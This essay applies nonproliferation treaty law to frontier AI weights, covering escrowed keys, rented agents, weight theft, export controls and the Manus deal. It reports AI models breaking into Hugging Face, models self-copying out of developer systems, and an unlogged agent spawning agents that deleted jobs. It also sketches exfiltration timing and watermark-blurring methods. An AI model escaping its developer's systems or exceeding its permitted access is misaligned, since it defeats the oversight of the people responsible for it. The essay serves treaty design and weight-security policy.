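Now suppose that war threatens the forgoing state, and the company, with its government's approval, sends the key that decrypts the weights and lets the state take them out of the sealed hardware. Within a day, the state's locked copy has become an unrestricted one. An inspector watching for the movement of a two-terabyte file would see nothing unusual, because almost nothing has crossed the border. A common type of encryption key is 256 bits long, or 32 bytes.

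This is clearly a transfer of control. The American position on NATO doesn't really deny that the equivalent step with a bomb would be one too, but relies on the argument that the treaty would stop applying in war. According to Alberque, American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1966 that the treaty would not govern control of the weapons during a general war, when "all bets are off".

Hood rejects the wartime exception, the only part of the nuclear-sharing dispute that she thinks the law settles. The treaty has no provision for lapsing in war. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which suggests that each state must decide to leave and that the treaty does not end automatically. The 1985 review conference also agreed on the aim of preventing further proliferation "under any circumstances". Her reading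 of the text is convincing, although a government close to nuclear war might not consult the treaty.

An emergency exception would do more lasting damage for AI than for nuclear weapons. If a crisis passes without nuclear war, the Americans can take their bombs back into custody and count them. A supplier can't do this with decrypted weights, because the receiving state could have copied them within hours. The exception would therefore create a permanent holder every time a supplier used it.

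The crisis could also be a supplier's bankruptcy. Companies that depend on a supplier's software often ask it to leave the source code with an escrow agent, a third party who releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A government that used a foreign model to collect its taxes would have good reason to want the same arrangement for the key. But from the day it signed, the government would have a conditional right to the weights, and the supplier could not block the release once the condition was met. Johnson's definition covers a "right" as well as an ability, though it is unclear whether he meant to include conditional rights. An AI agreement should treat signing the escrow contract as the breach. Otherwise the breach would occur only when the agent released the key, and by then little could be done about it.

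### Ten thousand rented agents

A ministry might have no copy at all, locked or unlocked. Suppose it rents ten thousand AI agents from a foreign supplier over a network. An agent is a model set up to carry out long tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Running day and night, ten thousand of them would put in 240,000 hours a day, as many as 30,000 officials working eight hours each. (This differs from renting chips, on which the ministry could train a model of its own.)

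A ministry that directs AI agents running on a model hosted abroad has arguably acquired that model. A nuclear weapon is valuable mainly because its owner could fire it, though most are never fired, so custody matters a great deal because it largely determines who could fire one. A model is valuable for the work it does, and the ministry gets that work whether or not it has the weights. If the agents can design weapons or break into computer networks, a neighbouring state has little reason to feel safer because the weights are abroad. The ministry also tells the agents what to do from hour to hour, which fits the broader dictionary meaning of control, as a directing influence.

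A supplier that sells access to a model can log every request and revoke the customer's access. If it closes a ministry's account, the ministry loses its agents. Even with an account, the ministry can't retrain the model to remove its refusals or run more agents than the supplier will sell. A state with an unrestricted copy can retrain the model and run it without a supplier monitoring its use, limiting the number of agents or cutting off access.

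The reply is right about the difference, but it depends on the supplier acting against a customer that does forbidden work. The NPT's critics worried in 1967 about leaving so much to private companies, and here a company would have to decide whether to give up one of its largest customers. Its government might also be glad to see an ally do that work. The supplier's monitoring protects other states only if someone tells them what it finds.

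Revoking access also does not undo work already done. The ministry keeps the designs, code and analysis that the agents have produced, and if the agents have spent a year helping its engineers build a frontier model, it keeps the model too. A treaty modelled on Article II could treat the agents' help as assistance in manufacture, without stretching the word "acquire" to cover it.

Counting all access as acquisition would have absurd results. A student in a forgoing state who subscribed to a foreign chatbot would put the state in breach, or at least cause a dispute over whether it was. Such a broad definition would also make it much harder to persuade states to join the agreement. The NPT offers non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons, and access to models is the obvious equivalent for states that give up building them.

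On balance, hosted access should not count as acquiring a model unless the treaty says so. Whether it should say so depends on the treaty's purpose. The MIRI draft is meant to stop people from creating more dangerous models, so it can allow the use of existing ones. An agreement meant to deny states a military advantage would need to limit particular functions or the scale of use, because a defence ministry could run ten thousand agents through hosted access.

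### How suppliers already ration access

Suppliers have begun to set limits of this kind themselves. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which carries the tightest restrictions in its safety framework. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Two customers with access to Astra can therefore do quite different things with it, so a treaty that simply allowed or banned "access" would not separate the capabilities OpenAI considers dangerous from the rest.

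Other refusals depend on who the customer is. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. One reason it gave was that such companies could use its models to advance their own AI development. China's export rules use a related idea, the "actual controller" of a company.

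When SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, bought the coding-tool company Cursor, OpenAI responded by announcing on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. It proposed 12 November, 76 days later, as the end date.

These decisions show that suppliers regard access as valuable enough to withhold, which supports the argument for regulating it. They also support the reply, since they show that a supplier can refuse or drop a customer. But they are company policies, made partly for commercial reasons, which a company can reverse without anyone's permission and which work only if the supplier knows who its customer is. A government that wanted Astra badly enough could buy through a reseller or a front company with respectable owners. It might also decide that rented access was too easy to lose, and look for a copy of the weights that no supplier could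 withdraw.

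## Theft, leaks and seizure of weights

A state might steal a copy of a model if it can't buy one. Article II of the NPT forbids a state to receive a weapon from "any transferor whatsoever", but when government hackers copy a model from a company's machines, no one has transferred it. The theft therefore falls under "otherwise acquire".

An employee who copies the weights and passes them to a foreign government is a transferor, at least on Shaker's reading, which includes private persons. So is a criminal gang that steals a model and sells it to a state. Without the residual clause, a state would be in breach if it bribed an employee for the weights but not if it used its own hackers to steal them, a result drafters are unlikely to want.

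The clause would not cover spies who break into a company's network but leave without the weights, because they have acquired nothing. A private company in a forgoing state might also steal a model for its own use, and the NPT places no express duty on states to prevent such theft. An AI agreement would need such a duty, because companies have at least as much use for a stolen model as governments do.

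### How well companies guard their weights

In a 2024 report for RAND, an American policy research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs. The team also identified 38 distinct kinds of attack and rated how feasible each was for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded government operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

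People still use these levels, and most public statements since then put the leading companies around the middle of the scale. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that they are at roughly SL3, which should disrupt crime syndicates and insiders but not nation-states. This is one commentator's estimate, but it fits what Anthropic says about its own security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a security standard meant to protect its weights against non-state attackers. It had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the same month it narrowed the standard's scope to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state.

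Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even this standard. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company promises protection against corporate espionage teams, which the post takes to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies have far more money than a criminal gang, and they supply Anthropic with computing power. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* complains that Google DeepMind's planned security levels are only non-binding recommendations.

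Anthropic's position had not changed much by August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic still puts sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers out of scope, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic has some interest in saying that its competitors are no better, and nobody has published an independent audit to settle the question. Still, the admission deserves some weight, because companies rarely volunteer that a foreign government could steal from them.

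SL5 is meant to plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A non-profit task force produced this draft standard, with contributions from security staff at several leading AI companies. The standard is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and it starts with buildings and chips because those take years to design and procure. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

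In April 2026, a group of US senators asked the heads of nine companies whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies for reporting security threats to the government, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). If Anthropic is right, the companies could not prevent such theft. An AI agreement signed in the next couple of years would therefore have to rely mainly on the major intelligence services choosing not to steal models, or fearing exposure if they did.

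The agreement would also give them a stronger motive to steal. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as companies check their customers more strictly and make distillation harder, because these measures leave fewer easy ways to get a model's capabilities. A treaty that closed off purchase, rented chips and distillation would have the same effect on a larger scale.

### What thieves have taken so far

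Several thefts and leaks at AI companies have become public, and none of those below is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights:

- In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.
- In March 2026 documents about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model leaked, as Curry (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*, reported. He mentions documents, not weights.
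- In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. Toner thinks much of it could be used to train advanced models.
- In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, which stayed within their reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They could use the model, but according to rud.is they did not get its weights.
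- In July 2026 AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reported that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials, and did not mention stolen weights.

The Mercor case shows that size alone does not protect a file from theft. The hackers took four terabytes of data, twice what a trillion weights would fill at two bytes each.

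The most fully documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. He uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. According to the 2025 indictment, there were more than 1,000 files. They contained trade secrets about the machines used for training: Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The reports of the charges mention no model weights.

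In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reported. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too light. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

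The espionage ruling suggests how hard it could be to prove a breach of a treaty. The court had the files, the upload dates and an 11-day trial. It also heard about Ding's business in China and, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, his application in late 2023 to a talent programme backed by the Chinese government. The judge still found the evidence too weak to show what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files. An accuser under an AI agreement would similarly have to prove that a state was behind a theft, as well as the theft itself, usually with much less evidence. It might not need to meet a criminal court's standard of proof, but other governments would want more than suspicion.

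Ding and the OpenAI intruder took know-how, which the NPT's wording covers poorly. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts weights, which are a single digital object, with the methods for building better models, which are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of these methods can be passed on in a short conversation. On a strict reading, "otherwise acquire" doesn't cover know-how, just as it didn't cover Libya's weapon documents. The ban on assistance does, but the victim of a theft isn't assisting anyone. A state that stole a training method would therefore probably not be in breach until it started to manufacture a model. To make the theft itself a breach, drafters would need to mention stolen know-how explicitly.

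Weights have also leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. None of these models was the strongest of its day.

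The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. The attackers most likely to succeed are also the best at hiding, and copying weights leaves the originals in place. A government that learned of a theft through its own spies might also keep quiet to protect them.

### A seized data centre

Suppose a foreign company runs its model from a data centre in a forgoing state, and the government's soldiers seize the building. Nobody consented to a transfer, so the state has again "otherwise acquired" whatever it now holds. The main difference from spying is that the company knows about it immediately.

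People have worried about the seizure of nuclear weapons too. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is thought to keep nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. If Turkish forces had taken the bombs, the United States would at least have known how many were missing.

A state that seizes a data centre can use the weights straight away and without restriction if they are unencrypted, but otherwise it must first find a way to decrypt them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the makers of commercial AI chips do not design the chips' protections to withstand physical attack. Their draft calls for chips that resist tampering and can erase sensitive data when they detect it, but companies can't rely on today's chips to do this.

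An AI agreement should therefore treat the seizure itself as the breach. If the breach came only when the state decrypted the weights, it would happen out of sight, and the state could deny for years that it had tried.

Governments seize computers for ordinary reasons, such as a fraud investigation or a bankruptcy, so a rule that made every seizure a breach would put foreign AI companies beyond the reach of local law. The agreement could allow the police to switch the machines off and seal them, provided the state notified the treaty body that day and let inspectors check the seals. That would work reasonably well for locked copies, but same-day notice is too late for readable weights, since copying a terabyte can take minutes. The safer rule is to keep readable weights out of forgoing states, although that would cost suppliers some business and might slow the service for customers there.

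### A copy that nobody asked for

A state might also find a copy of a model that it never tried to get. The police could find one on a drive in a criminal's flat, or a university could discover that a student had downloaded a leaked model. A model might even have made the copy itself. Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to copy themselves out of their developer's systems as a security threat, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that models can get into another company's computers without anyone telling them to.

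The state has not acquired such a copy in the usual sense, because it did nothing to get it. If a ministry then starts using the model, the state has surely acquired it. The difficult case is a state that finds a copy and keeps it without using it. As with the warheads left in Ukraine, "acquire" doesn't clearly cover keeping something that is already there.

Other arms treaties deal with this better than the NPT. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from retaining biological weapons as well as acquiring them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons, and also covers those that another state abandoned on a member's territory without its consent. A member that discovers such weapons has 180 days to report them, and they must then be destroyed under international supervision.

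An AI agreement needs a similar duty to report and delete, with a deadline of a few days because a found file is easy to copy. If a state deletes the file before reporting it, nobody can tell what it was, but if it waits for inspectors, it has the model in the meantime. The state could instead compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and then lock the drive away. The rightful holder can compare the hash with those of its own files without anyone sending the weights. Any change to the file changes the hash, so identifying a modified copy would require the lineage tests used on fine-tuned models.

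A dishonest state could still report one copy, publicly delete it and keep another. But the duty to report is worth having because it lets an honest government come forward without confessing to a breach. It also takes away a dishonest government's best excuse: if inspectors later find an unreported copy, the state can't simply say that it came across the file by accident.

The duty would be hard to apply after a public leak, when thousands of people might have the file on their own drives. It would make sense to apply it only to governments and to anyone with enough chips to run the model. Running a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes a lot of hardware, since the weights alone would fill the memory of 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. But the MIRI draft would let someone have up to 16 H100s without declaring them, which is just about enough to run a stolen model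 of that size, so the draft's chip limit is little help against theft.

Holders also need a duty to report. A company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons to keep it quiet, and its government may not want to admit that a rival has the model. If they say nothing, other states won't know there is a copy to look for.

### Catching a theft at the source

A holder's best chance to stop a theft is while the file is still leaving the building. One obvious measure is to limit how much data can get out. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection:

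| A trillion weights, stored at | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a byte each | 0.5 terabytes | 7 minutes | 500 days |
| One byte each | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 1,000 days |
| Two bytes each | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 2,000 days |

Ten gigabits a second is an ordinary speed inside a data centre, whereas one gigabyte a day is about 93 kilobits a second, less than twice the speed of an old dial-up modem. A thief who stayed hidden for 1,000 days would have a model nearly three years old. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train an equally capable model, which would amount to about a twentyfold drop by then.

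Thiergart and colleagues would build such a cap into the hardware around the machines that hold the weights. It is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the theft. They acknowledge that it depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to leave. This may not be true of a popular commercial model. Models write text in tokens, which average about four bytes each in English. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out four terabytes, enough for four copies of the model at one byte per weight. A cap of one gigabyte would allow only about 250 million tokens. Hard caps therefore suit a model that a company uses internally, the main case the draft is meant to cover, better than one it sells to the public.

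Storing the weights less precisely shortens the time needed to copy them out, as the table shows, but usually reduces quality. A thief with access to ten sites, each with its own copy and its own cap, could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in 100 days. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Under the draft, large transfers between sites would have to go on encrypted drives, so the company would have to watch the people carrying them. The company would also need two people to authorise critical operations on the weights, which stops a lone insider but not two working together.

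Companies can also log every use of the weights and look for unusual patterns, but this helps only if the logs are complete and someone reads them. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee whose AI use was not logged set an agent to work on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions. If the agent had copied something instead, Anthropic might not have noticed. Logs are also weak against people who handle the weights as part of their job, because theft can look like normal work.

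Another option is for the holder to mark each site's or customer's copy with tiny, distinct changes to the weights that don't affect how the model performs. If a copy turns up, the mark shows where it came from. Mistral said its leaked model carried a watermark of this kind. But a mark helps only after somebody recovers the file, which may never happen if a government keeps a stolen model on a closed network. Further training or rounding of the weights may also erase the mark.

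The remaining risk comes from people who work with the models. In the April letters, the senators asked how each company vets staff with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals have access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Counting nationalities is a crude test because it would flag many loyal employees and miss an American who might steal weights to pay off debts. Colleagues are often better placed to notice something odd. While Ding was in China, he had an intern use his Google identification card to make it look as if he was in the office, so at least one colleague knew he wasn't there.

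Employees will report theft or poor security only if it is safe to do so. Toner notes that whistleblower laws in the US mostly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who reports a theft would probably be covered, but one who warns that the weights are badly guarded might not be. An AI agreement could require holders to protect both. It could also require forgoing states to protect engineers who report that a laboratory is running a model it didn't train. Few people would risk making such a report in a country where the theft was government policy, but a single report could identify the thief, which a holder's logs often can't do.

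## Buying, licensing or taking over a model

A deal usually leaves more evidence than a theft, because the buyer and seller need a contract, a payment and lawyers. The NPT's wording also fits deals better, since the seller hands something over. But a state can buy the company that owns a model, or hire the people who built it, without transferring any files, and the treaty's negotiators in the 1960s had little reason to consider either case.

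### Deals under Article II

A state that buys model weights or accepts them as a gift has received a transfer. The terms of the transfer make no difference, because the United States and the Soviet Union told the United Arab Republic that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already ruled out the spread of nuclear weapons in any form.

Some suppliers license a model by installing it on the customer's own servers, often because the customer has data that it can't send elsewhere. If the customer can read the weights, it has an unrestricted copy in practice and has therefore received a transfer, even though the contract forbids copying.

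A ban modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would leave a gap for private customers. Article I of the treaty forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but Article II binds only the non-nuclear-weapon state itself. Under such a ban, if a private bank in a state that had forgone frontier AI licensed a model, the state holding the model would be in breach, but the forgoing state could say that it had received nothing. This gap was tolerable in 1968 because private companies don't buy nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to oblige forgoing states to stop their companies from receiving models, as well as to prevent theft.

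Suppose instead that a forgoing state's investment fund buys a developer in another country. The weights stay on the same machines, but the fund can now choose the directors, who can order a copy. Article II covers this fairly well, because it also bans receiving control over a weapon "directly, or indirectly". It is harder to decide how large a stake amounts to control. A fund with 40% of the shares and the right to appoint the chief executive may well control the model, while one with 10% and no say in management is only an investor. Even full ownership gives less control than a copy at home would, since the country where the machines are located can forbid the export of the weights.

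A developer might also move to a forgoing state of its own accord, perhaps for lower taxes, and take its model weights with it. The same company has the model before and after the move, so it is hard to identify a transfer. Only "otherwise acquire" could cover this case, and the state would probably argue that it had only allowed a company to open an office.

Engineers who change employers and bring no files transfer only know-how, so hiring them does not count as receiving a model. If a state recruits a foreign team to build a frontier model, it is seeking assistance in manufacture, which Article II forbids even if the project fails. If it hires the same people to teach, or to build a small model that the agreement allows, it does not violate the agreement, although the team could start on a larger model later. Telling the two cases apart would depend on William Foster's test of purpose.

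After the Soviet collapse, governments worried that unpaid weapons scientists would go to work for states seeking nuclear weapons. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid these scientists to do civilian research. Doing the same to keep AI researchers at home would be expensive, because companies already pay the best of them millions of dollars a year. A treaty can forbid recruiting researchers for a prohibited project, but it can do very little about what those researchers already know.

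Some deals combine a licence with recruitment. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including two of its founders, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, largely to license its models. Britain's competition regulator treated the arrangement as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought Inflection, and cleared it that September. Treaty inspectors would need similar freedom to judge a deal as a whole. Otherwise a state could split a takeover into a permitted licence for an older model and ordinary job offers.

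### The American control on weights

Export rules define the transfer of a model more precisely than any treaty does. A treaty could not simply copy them, because they bind the supplier and allow a government to approve some transfers.

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. That threshold is a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit and about 33 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Later fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting the training data did not.

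The control applied worldwide, including to models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. A French developer using such chips could have needed an American licence to sell its model's weights to a Brazilian firm. The bureau would normally have refused licences outside a group of 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It reasoned that a terrorist group that got a model's weights even once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

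The rule left a good deal out:

- It did not control published weights, or models that somebody made by training published weights a little further. The allowance for further training was 2 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.
- It exempted closed models that were less capable than the best published one.
- It did not restrict hosted access.
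- Companies based in the United States or a partner country could keep weights abroad, except in Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, if they met certain security conditions.
- Those companies' foreign employees could work with the weights without a licence. American export law often treats showing technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, so without this exemption an American laboratory could have needed a licence for many of its own engineers.

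The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense for export control, since nobody needs to smuggle a model when they can download a better one for free. In a treaty, though, the least cautious developer could raise the limit for everyone by publishing a very strong model, which would make it legal to sell any weaker closed model to forgoing states. The exemption for published weights would also let a holder give a model to an ally by publishing its weights, though the holder's rivals would get them too.

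Nobody tested these definitions in practice. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the export classification for weights, 4E091, along with most of the rest of the rule. The same measure tightened controls on chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

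The United States no longer has a general licensing rule written for model weights, but it can still act against particular models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Trung Quốc siết chặt xuất khẩu công nghệ trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed, in Announcement 48, to add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of export controls. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. AI technologies make up 23 of the 40, with six facing a ban and 17 a licence requirement, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. It described the additions as still a proposal on 17 November.

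According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the proposed AI bans cover certain tools for generating malicious code, some systems for detecting deepfakes, and high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems. They also cover large models that companies offer as services after training them on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

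Other large models would need a licence if they met any one of three tests: training compute of at least 10^26 operations, at least two trillion weights, or a place in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export. The licence requirement would cover weights, source code, architecture designs and methods for more efficient training. Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would also need a licence, with some exceptions.

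The size test matters most for now. ChinaTalk (2026) found no released Chinese model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put the highest at about 2 × 10^25. But it counted four with more than two trillion weights, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. A developer short of chips can limit training compute by building a model with a huge number of weights and using only a small fraction of them for each word. A treaty that used only the American threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered any of the four.

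Each of the other tests has a weakness. A developer can avoid a threshold of two trillion weights by stopping just short of it. A ranking keeps up with progress, but ChinaTalk points out that ranking bodies often disagree and that the proposal doesn't name one. Under a treaty, a ranking would also make an old model legal to acquire once ten newer ones had overtaken it, even if it was still as dangerous.

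One part of the announcement took effect immediately, requiring exporters to register exports of the listed technologies in advance and to register those already under way. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses a Chinese technology for use abroad, or lets its owner or "actual controller" become a foreign person or company. The commerce ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of the second case.

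These triggers match the transfers of a model and of control over it that Article II would cover. The triggers do not include hiring an engineer. The list of technologies includes training methods that a departing employee could explain to a new employer, but an ordinary job offer does not change the technology's owner or licence.

| | American rule of January 2025 | China's Announcement 48 |
|---|---|---|
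| Models needing a licence | Closed models at or above 10^26 operations, unless a published model is better | Models meeting the compute, size or ranking test, and some trained on sensitive data |
| Published weights | Exempt | Exempt once public; the first release would need a licence, which the ministries propose to make automatic |
| Hosted access | Not restricted | Not an export of the model |
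| Supplier's own machines abroad | Allowed outside Macau and arms-embargoed countries, with security conditions | Licence needed, possibly automatic |
| Status in November 2026 | Rescinded without ever being enforced | Registration in force, the rest proposed |

According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the core question is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) applies this to hosted access, where a company that moves covered weights to servers abroad has to assess that move separately, even if its customers never get the file. The ministry would treat the supplier's own cloud as a lower risk. This approach is also a sensible compromise for a treaty, because it would give inspectors a record of where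 each copy is without treating every foreign server as a breach.

Open release would be restricted less than the list of controls suggests. The spokesperson said that automatic licensing would essentially let companies release a model as soon as they reported it. Bans have no such exception, so a company could not publish a model trained on core data. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether automatic licensing will be a formality or a new way to control open releases. The ministries have not yet defined the procedure, so it could become either.

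### Meta's purchase of Manus

In ChinaTalk's view, the trigger for a change of owner or controller effectively turns the Manus case into a rule. Manus is an AI agent for tasks such as market research and coding. Engineers in Beijing built the early versions at a company called Butterfly Effect. In 2025 the company took American investment, closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion.

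In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into Meta's acquisition of Manus. In March regulators called two Manus co-founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, which reviews foreign investment, prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds* explains that China claimed jurisdiction over Manus, a Singaporean business, partly because its original Beijing company still existed, although Manus had been trying to close it.

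The order worked, at least formally. Lee (2026) reports in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus announced on 11 August that it was becoming independent again.

By the time of the April order, Manus's staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices and Meta had built some of the technology into its own products, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Regulators can make a buyer give back a company and close its accounts, but the buyer's engineers will still know what they learned in the meantime. Manus was not known for having a frontier model of its own. If it had had one, Meta would have had more than seven months between the purchase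 and the August announcement to copy it.

An AI agreement should therefore require approval before a takeover closes, and deny the buyer access to the weights until then. China also had leverage that a treaty body would lack, because it could stop the founders from going home. A body that could only publish a finding might have waited a long time for Meta to comply.

### The licensed copy that Mistral lost

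In January 2024, an employee of a Mistral customer leaked an older Mistral model, which an anonymous user posted on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. People who tried it noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's models, and Mistral confirmed the leak within days. Mistral had made the model by further training Meta's Llama 2.

Mistral did not explain how the watermark in the file worked, or whether it had used the mark to identify the customer. The mark did not help Mistral get the model back. Hobbyists converted the file into a format that was easier to train and combined it with other models, and their versions spread too.

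Mistral had agreed to let the customer have a copy, but no one else. Under Article II's wording, a forgoing state that downloaded the file would have received it from "any transferor whatsoever", so Mistral's lack of consent would not excuse it. Mistral's own position would be less clear, because the NPT doesn't mention negligence. An agreement could require holders to mark every readable copy they license and report where it is, and hold them responsible for a leak if they did neither.

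Two customers who compare their copies can find every weight that differs, then average or scramble those weights to blur both marks. A model with a trillion weights has room for long, repeated marks that would survive such an attempt by a few customers, but the designer has to plan for this before sending out the first copy.

### Declared deals and secret gifts

Commercial deals produce records in several places. China's registration form records the recipient, the end user and the intended use. Competition regulators review large mergers, and listed companies must tell shareholders about major purchases. Banks keep records of payments, and a $2 billion payment is hard to hide. China began its inquiry into Manus within days after Meta announced the deal.

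Each of these sources has gaps. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether a technology is on China's list. Many merger rules apply only to companies with large revenues, which a young AI developer may not have. A foreign state can also buy a stake through several funds, and a larger contract for chips or weapons can include a model without listing its price separately.

Treaty parties could narrow the gaps by keeping a shared register of every copy that a holder sends abroad, with its location and cryptographic hash. If inspectors found a prohibited model in a forgoing state that was not on the register, the state would have to explain where the model came from. The register should work reasonably well for companies, because competitors, auditors or disgruntled employees could report unregistered transfers and the companies' own governments could fine them.

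It would work much less well for a secret transfer between allied governments. The government responsible for issuing the licence would be making the transfer itself. It could leave the transfer off the register, charge nothing and supply an unmarked copy. Both governments would want to keep the transfer secret, whereas a company whose model was stolen would have reason to investigate. The file would fit on a drive in a diplomatic bag, which international law forbids other states to open.

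The weapon documents that Libya gave up reportedly included a Chinese design from the 1960s, which China is believed to have passed to Pakistan in the early 1980s. American intelligence had long suspected the transfer, but the documents came to light only because A. Q. Khan's network resold them some 20 years later. France's secret help with Israel's reactor at Dimona was discovered much sooner, partly because American spy planes photographed the building site. A state that already had a large data centre for permitted models could load an ally's model there without any new construction that might reveal the transfer.

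## Training on computers in another country

A company that can't get a finished model can train one itself, and the chips don't have to be in its own country. Suppose an Argentine company rents chips in a Norwegian data centre. Its engineers work from Portugal, and when training ends they send the weights to Buenos Aires over the internet. Suppose also that all three countries have promised not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" frontier models. At least one of them has presumably broken that promise, but the NPT's wording doesn't make it obvious which.

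### Who made the model

If the Argentine government ordered the training run, Argentina manufactured the model. Article II doesn't mention places, so the chips being in Norway is no defence. If the company acted on its own, Argentina is responsible only if the treaty obliged it to control its companies, and Article II doesn't clearly impose that obligation.

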